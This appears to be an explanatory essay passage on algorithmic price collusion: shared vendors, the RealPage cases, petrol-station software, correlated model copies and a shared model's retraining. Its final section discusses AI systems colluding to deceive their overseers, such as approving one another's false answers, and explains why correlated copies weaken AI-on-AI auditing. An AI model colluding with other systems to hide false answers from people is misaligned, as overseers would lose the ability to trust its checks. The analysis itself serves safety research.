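When a group included only a few agents, the agents adapted to the people and helped them agree. With more agents, neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing the shape. When agents made up 75 percent of the group, it agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. People had converged on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", whereas the agents' descriptions listed triangles and squares. In groups dominated by agents, people also reported agreeing less with the final description, even though they had come to use it. This last result is tentative because a group with 75 percent agents included only six people.

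The experiment varied the mix of people and agents but kept group size fixed. In practice, both may change at once. Three agents among 21 people make up 12.5 percent of the group, but if 60 more agents join and no more people do, the agents' share rises to 75 percent. The group might still agree just as strongly, but on a convention that its human members like less.

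## When do many agents behave like a few?

The arguments about numbers apply to independent decision-makers, and a market may have far fewer of these than it has firms or programs. One vendor may set prices for many sellers, many agents may run the same model and respond alike, or a central body may monitor and punish on everyone's behalf. A shared vendor can remove the incentive to undercut, but that incentive may be as strong as before when agents only share a model.

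### One vendor for many sellers

Suppose all ten sellers in a logit market let one vendor set their prices using software that maximises their combined profit. The market then has, in effect, one seller with ten products. The software will charge the joint-monopoly price of 2.23, because a customer that one seller takes from another adds nothing to the combined profit. The sellers don't need patience, threats or trust in one another to sustain this price.

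This works well only if nearly everyone signs up. If the vendor prices for some sellers and the rest compete on their own, the equilibrium prices of a single round are as follows:

| Sellers using the vendor | Their price | Price of the other sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | – | 1.28 |
| 5 of 10 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| 10 of 10 | 2.23 | – |

The tenth client raises the price by more than the first nine together. But the tenth seller earns more by staying out, making 0.12 per period as the only outsider and 0.10 as a client. When it stays out, each of the nine clients earns 0.05. Sellers are therefore still tempted, though now to leave the vendor rather than to cut a price. The vendor could counter this with long contracts, or by lowering every client's price when someone leaves.

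The result also depends on what the software maximises. If it chose the most profitable price for each client separately, taking the other prices as given, ten clients would end up at the competitive price of 1.28. A vendor whose fee is a share of its clients' profits has a reason to maximise their total profit instead.

### Rents and petrol

The best-known dispute over a shared vendor concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case began in August 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's list of filings in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. An amended complaint followed in January 2025, and the defendants came to include several large landlords. The government alleged that landlords entered confidential data into the software and received recommendations based on their competitors' data.

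RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The settlement bars its software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). It included no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Law360's regularly updated case page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) is less clear about whether the approval was final, since its summary calls it preliminary.

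The government has settled with landlords one at a time. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge. Tenants brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee has approved settlements in that case worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right.

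Fifty landlords are far too many for tacit collusion by the usual standards, so the tenants' case depends on the software having coordinated their rents. The settlements do not establish that it did, and high rents would not prove it, because programs that learn separately can also overcharge. Baek, Farias and Wu give an example in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), in which each firm tries random prices for a while and then sets its price as if it had no rivals. They tested the robustness of their results with a demand model of the American rental market.

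The Willow Bridge judgment is designed to keep landlords' decisions separate. Willow Bridge's own software may not pool confidential data from properties with different owners, either to recommend rents or to train its model. The company also may not use outside software that rewards it for accepting recommendations, or agree with another owner to use a particular product. But landlords can still independently choose the same software and give it the same public asking rents. Their prices could then move together even though nobody is maximising their joint profit.

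Courts have not settled how free clients must be to reject a pricing vendor's recommendations. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp describes hotels that shared a vendor and followed its recommendations most of the time, though they didn't have to. A federal appeals court rejected the claim against the hotels, which Hovenkamp thinks was a mistake. A recent California law covers common pricing algorithms when someone coerces another person into adopting a recommended price. But coercion matters less for counting decision-makers than how often clients follow the advice, because a client who voluntarily accepts every recommendation adds no independent decision.

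German petrol stations provide better evidence of an effect on prices. Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) studied stations that began to use pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* summarises their main result, that margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28 percent when both had adopted the software. Margins did not change at stations with no local rival, which suggests that the software did not raise margins just by pricing better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

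Either a shared vendor or separate programs that learned to collude could explain this pattern. The markets with three stations fit learned collusion slightly better. In a three-seller logit market, a vendor that maximised the joint profit of only two sellers would raise their price from 1.37 to 1.54, whereas the German margins did not rise until the third station adopted the software. However, petrol differs little between stations, so one station without the software may have been enough to keep prices down. The study covers very small markets and does not show whether software could have the same effect among ten stations.

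### Many copies of one model

Agents that run the same model remain separate sellers, but their choices may be correlated. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this reduces the variety among them. Suppose n agents make equally variable choices, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ. The average of their choices then varies as much as the average of this many independent agents:

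$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

When the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.3, 100 agents have the variation of about three independent ones. Adding 900 more makes almost no difference, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

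This number measures variation, not incentives. Each of the 100 sellers still keeps all the profit it gains by undercutting the others, and if they respond alike, they may all cut their prices at once. About half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and the five identical sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study never agreed on a price. A single seller with several products would not produce either result.

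Correlation can still make it easier to start colluding, because it makes each seller less uncertain about what the others will do. If nine independent rivals each charge a high price half of the time, they all do so together in only 0.2 percent of periods. Now suppose that all ten sellers make the same choice in 30 percent of periods and decide independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.3. A seller that tries a high price will then find all nine rivals doing the same 30 percent of the time. With three independent sellers, the chance that both rivals do the same would be 25 percent, so here the effective number is a fair guide to how often everyone tries a high price together, but not to whether they will keep charging it once they notice that undercutting is profitable.

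### A shared model that learns from its users

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes how a shared model could keep prices high without any seller intending it. Two sellers ask the same language model for a price each round and follow its advice. In one example, each earns 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. This is a social dilemma, because the low price earns a seller 0.5 more whatever the other charges, yet both earn more if both charge the high price.

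In each round, the model leans towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. Each seller separately receives advice that matches this leaning with probability f, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The provider occasionally retrains the model on both sellers' results, and θ rises if high prices have earned more on average than low ones.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and f is 0.85. A seller that receives high-price advice then has a 74.5 percent chance that its rival received the same advice. High prices therefore earn 2.62 on average and low prices 2.38, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. If the sellers had received independent advice, high prices would have earned 2.25 and low prices 2.75, and retraining would have made the model recommend high prices less often. Learners whose experiments coincide make a similar error, but here the shared model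 causes the coincidence.

High prices can last only if fidelity is above a threshold:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

where r is the profit when both charge the high price divided by the profit when both charge the low one. In the example r is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with θ above 0.15 moves towards a θ of 0.85, where both sellers charge the high price in 61 percent of rounds.

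This prediction assumes that the provider retrains on a large amount of data each time. With less data, chance can push the model towards low prices. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each amount of data, starting from a θ of 0.5. When the provider retrained after every round, 15 percent of runs ended with high prices. This rose to 70 percent when it retrained after every four rounds, 95 percent after every 16 and 100 percent after every 64. They point out that real providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, which would allow a lot of data to accumulate.

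Even after high prices have settled in, a seller that ignored the model's advice and always charged the low price would earn about 14 percent more. High prices last because sellers follow the advice, so they are much less secure than they would be if a vendor controlled the prices.

Cao and Hu leave open what happens with more than two sellers, but their example suggests that the answer depends on how rivals' prices affect profit. With two sellers, each earns 1.5 more when its rival charges the high price, regardless of its own price. With more sellers, if that gain is proportional to the share of rivals charging the high price, the threshold stays at 0.79, because average profits then depend only on how often any two sellers receive the same advice. If a seller gets the 1.5 only when every rival charges the high price, the threshold rises to 0.84 with five sellers, 0.91 with ten and 0.99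 with a hundred. Firms may be able to reach even 0.99, since they often set a model to give the same answer to the same question every time.

No experiment has tested this mechanism, and it relies on a strong assumption about retraining. The provider would have to learn competing sellers' prices and profits, and this information would have to change the model's pricing advice despite everything else in its training data. In a revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), Cao and Hu conclude that using different AI providers pushes prices towards the competitive level. Prices were not clearly lower in Lee's mixed markets, but that experiment did not test the theory because nobody retrained the models while it ran.

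Learning separately can give the opposite result. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that each estimate demand from their own sales. If all of them account for their rivals' prices, prices converge to the competitive level with two or more sellers. A seller that ignores its rivals' prices earns less than one that accounts for them, so sellers in this setting have no reason to prefer the simpler program. The contrast with Cao and Hu suggests that pooling sellers' experience is more dangerous than letting many programs learn separately.

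### A central body that monitors everyone

Human cartels are often larger than theory predicts. Davies and Olczak (2008) examined merger cases in which the European Commission worried about tacit collusion, and found that it appeared to see a risk only in markets with two fairly equal firms. Laboratory experiments led them to much the same conclusion. Yet the prosecuted cartels in their sample had six members on average, often more, and the members often differed considerably in size.

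Prosecuted cartels can rely on an explicit agreement, and many have had someone to collect sales figures and deal with cheats. A central office can monitor 100 members by checking 100 sets of accounts, but if the members all watch one another, they have 4,950 pairs to cover. The office can also punish offenders one at a time, as the maple syrup federation does.

The average of six is not a reliable guide to the usual size of successful cartels, because the sample includes only those that authorities caught. Larger cartels have more members who might confess. If each member has an independent 5 percent chance of confessing in a given year, the chance that at least one confesses is about 10 percent in a two-firm cartel and 26 percent in a six-firm cartel. Pairs of firms may also be missing from the sample because they can coordinate without an illegal agreement. Davies and Olczak caution that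 their evidence is indirect, but it does show that when firms can organise, their number alone is not enough to predict whether they will coordinate.

In the same way, a platform could monitor software sellers and penalise any that undercut the others. Each seller could still set its own price, unlike when one vendor sets every price. The number of sellers would then matter mainly because it affects the cost of monitoring, which is low for software.

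### Would many AI systems find it hard to conspire?

The difficulty of colluding in large groups also appears in arguments about AI safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as one agent with its own goals, partly because people could use some systems to check others. Collusion here means that the systems cooperate to deceive the people relying on them, for instance by approving one another's false answers.

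In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that such collusion becomes harder as systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some act as auditors or competitors. Adding systems can also make it harder. Drexler considers these conditions easy to arrange and useful for other reasons, and concludes that people could safely use even superintelligent systems to work on safety problems.

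Copies of one model are neither diverse nor independent. Suppose each system that checks a false answer has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If the checkers act independently, the answer goes undetected 11 percent of the time with ten checkers and practically never with 100. But if there is a 30 percent chance that all the checkers behave as a single checker, it goes undetected 32 percent of the time with ten and 24 percent with 100. Adding more copies cannot bring that below 24 percent. Models from different companies may be correlated too, since they are trained on much of the same public text, and some companies train their models on the outputs of others.

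Using the same model does not always lead to the same action, however. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so the others have good reason to pursue a compound further down the algorithm's list.

It is less certain that identical AI agents would manage this. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that identical learners can get stuck when they need to choose different actions. The agents start with the same settings and adjust them in the same way, so none learns to choose differently from the rest. In the drug example, 100 agents choosing at random among 100 compounds would leave about 37 compounds unexamined. This limits what copies can achieve together, including in any scheme that requires different roles, but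 it would not stop them from all staying silent about a false answer.

The pricing experiments partly support both sides. Copies of one model had more trouble keeping prices high in markets of four and five sellers than in smaller ones, so using identical models did not cancel the effect of adding sellers. But Lee's results suggest that buying models from several companies is weak protection against coordination. Prices fell more reliably when Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different goals or different information, at least with their main model. That agrees with Drexler's emphasis on situations and roles, although those experiments had only two sellers, and none involved systems checking each other's work.

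It also matters whether a system gains by exposing the others. Colluding sellers in a market always have an incentive to defect. An AI auditor has one only if its developers reward it for reporting other systems' false answers and can tell when a report is correct. Without that reward, auditors that approve one another's answers would be following a convention rather than facing a social dilemma, and language models have settled on conventions in populations of hundreds.
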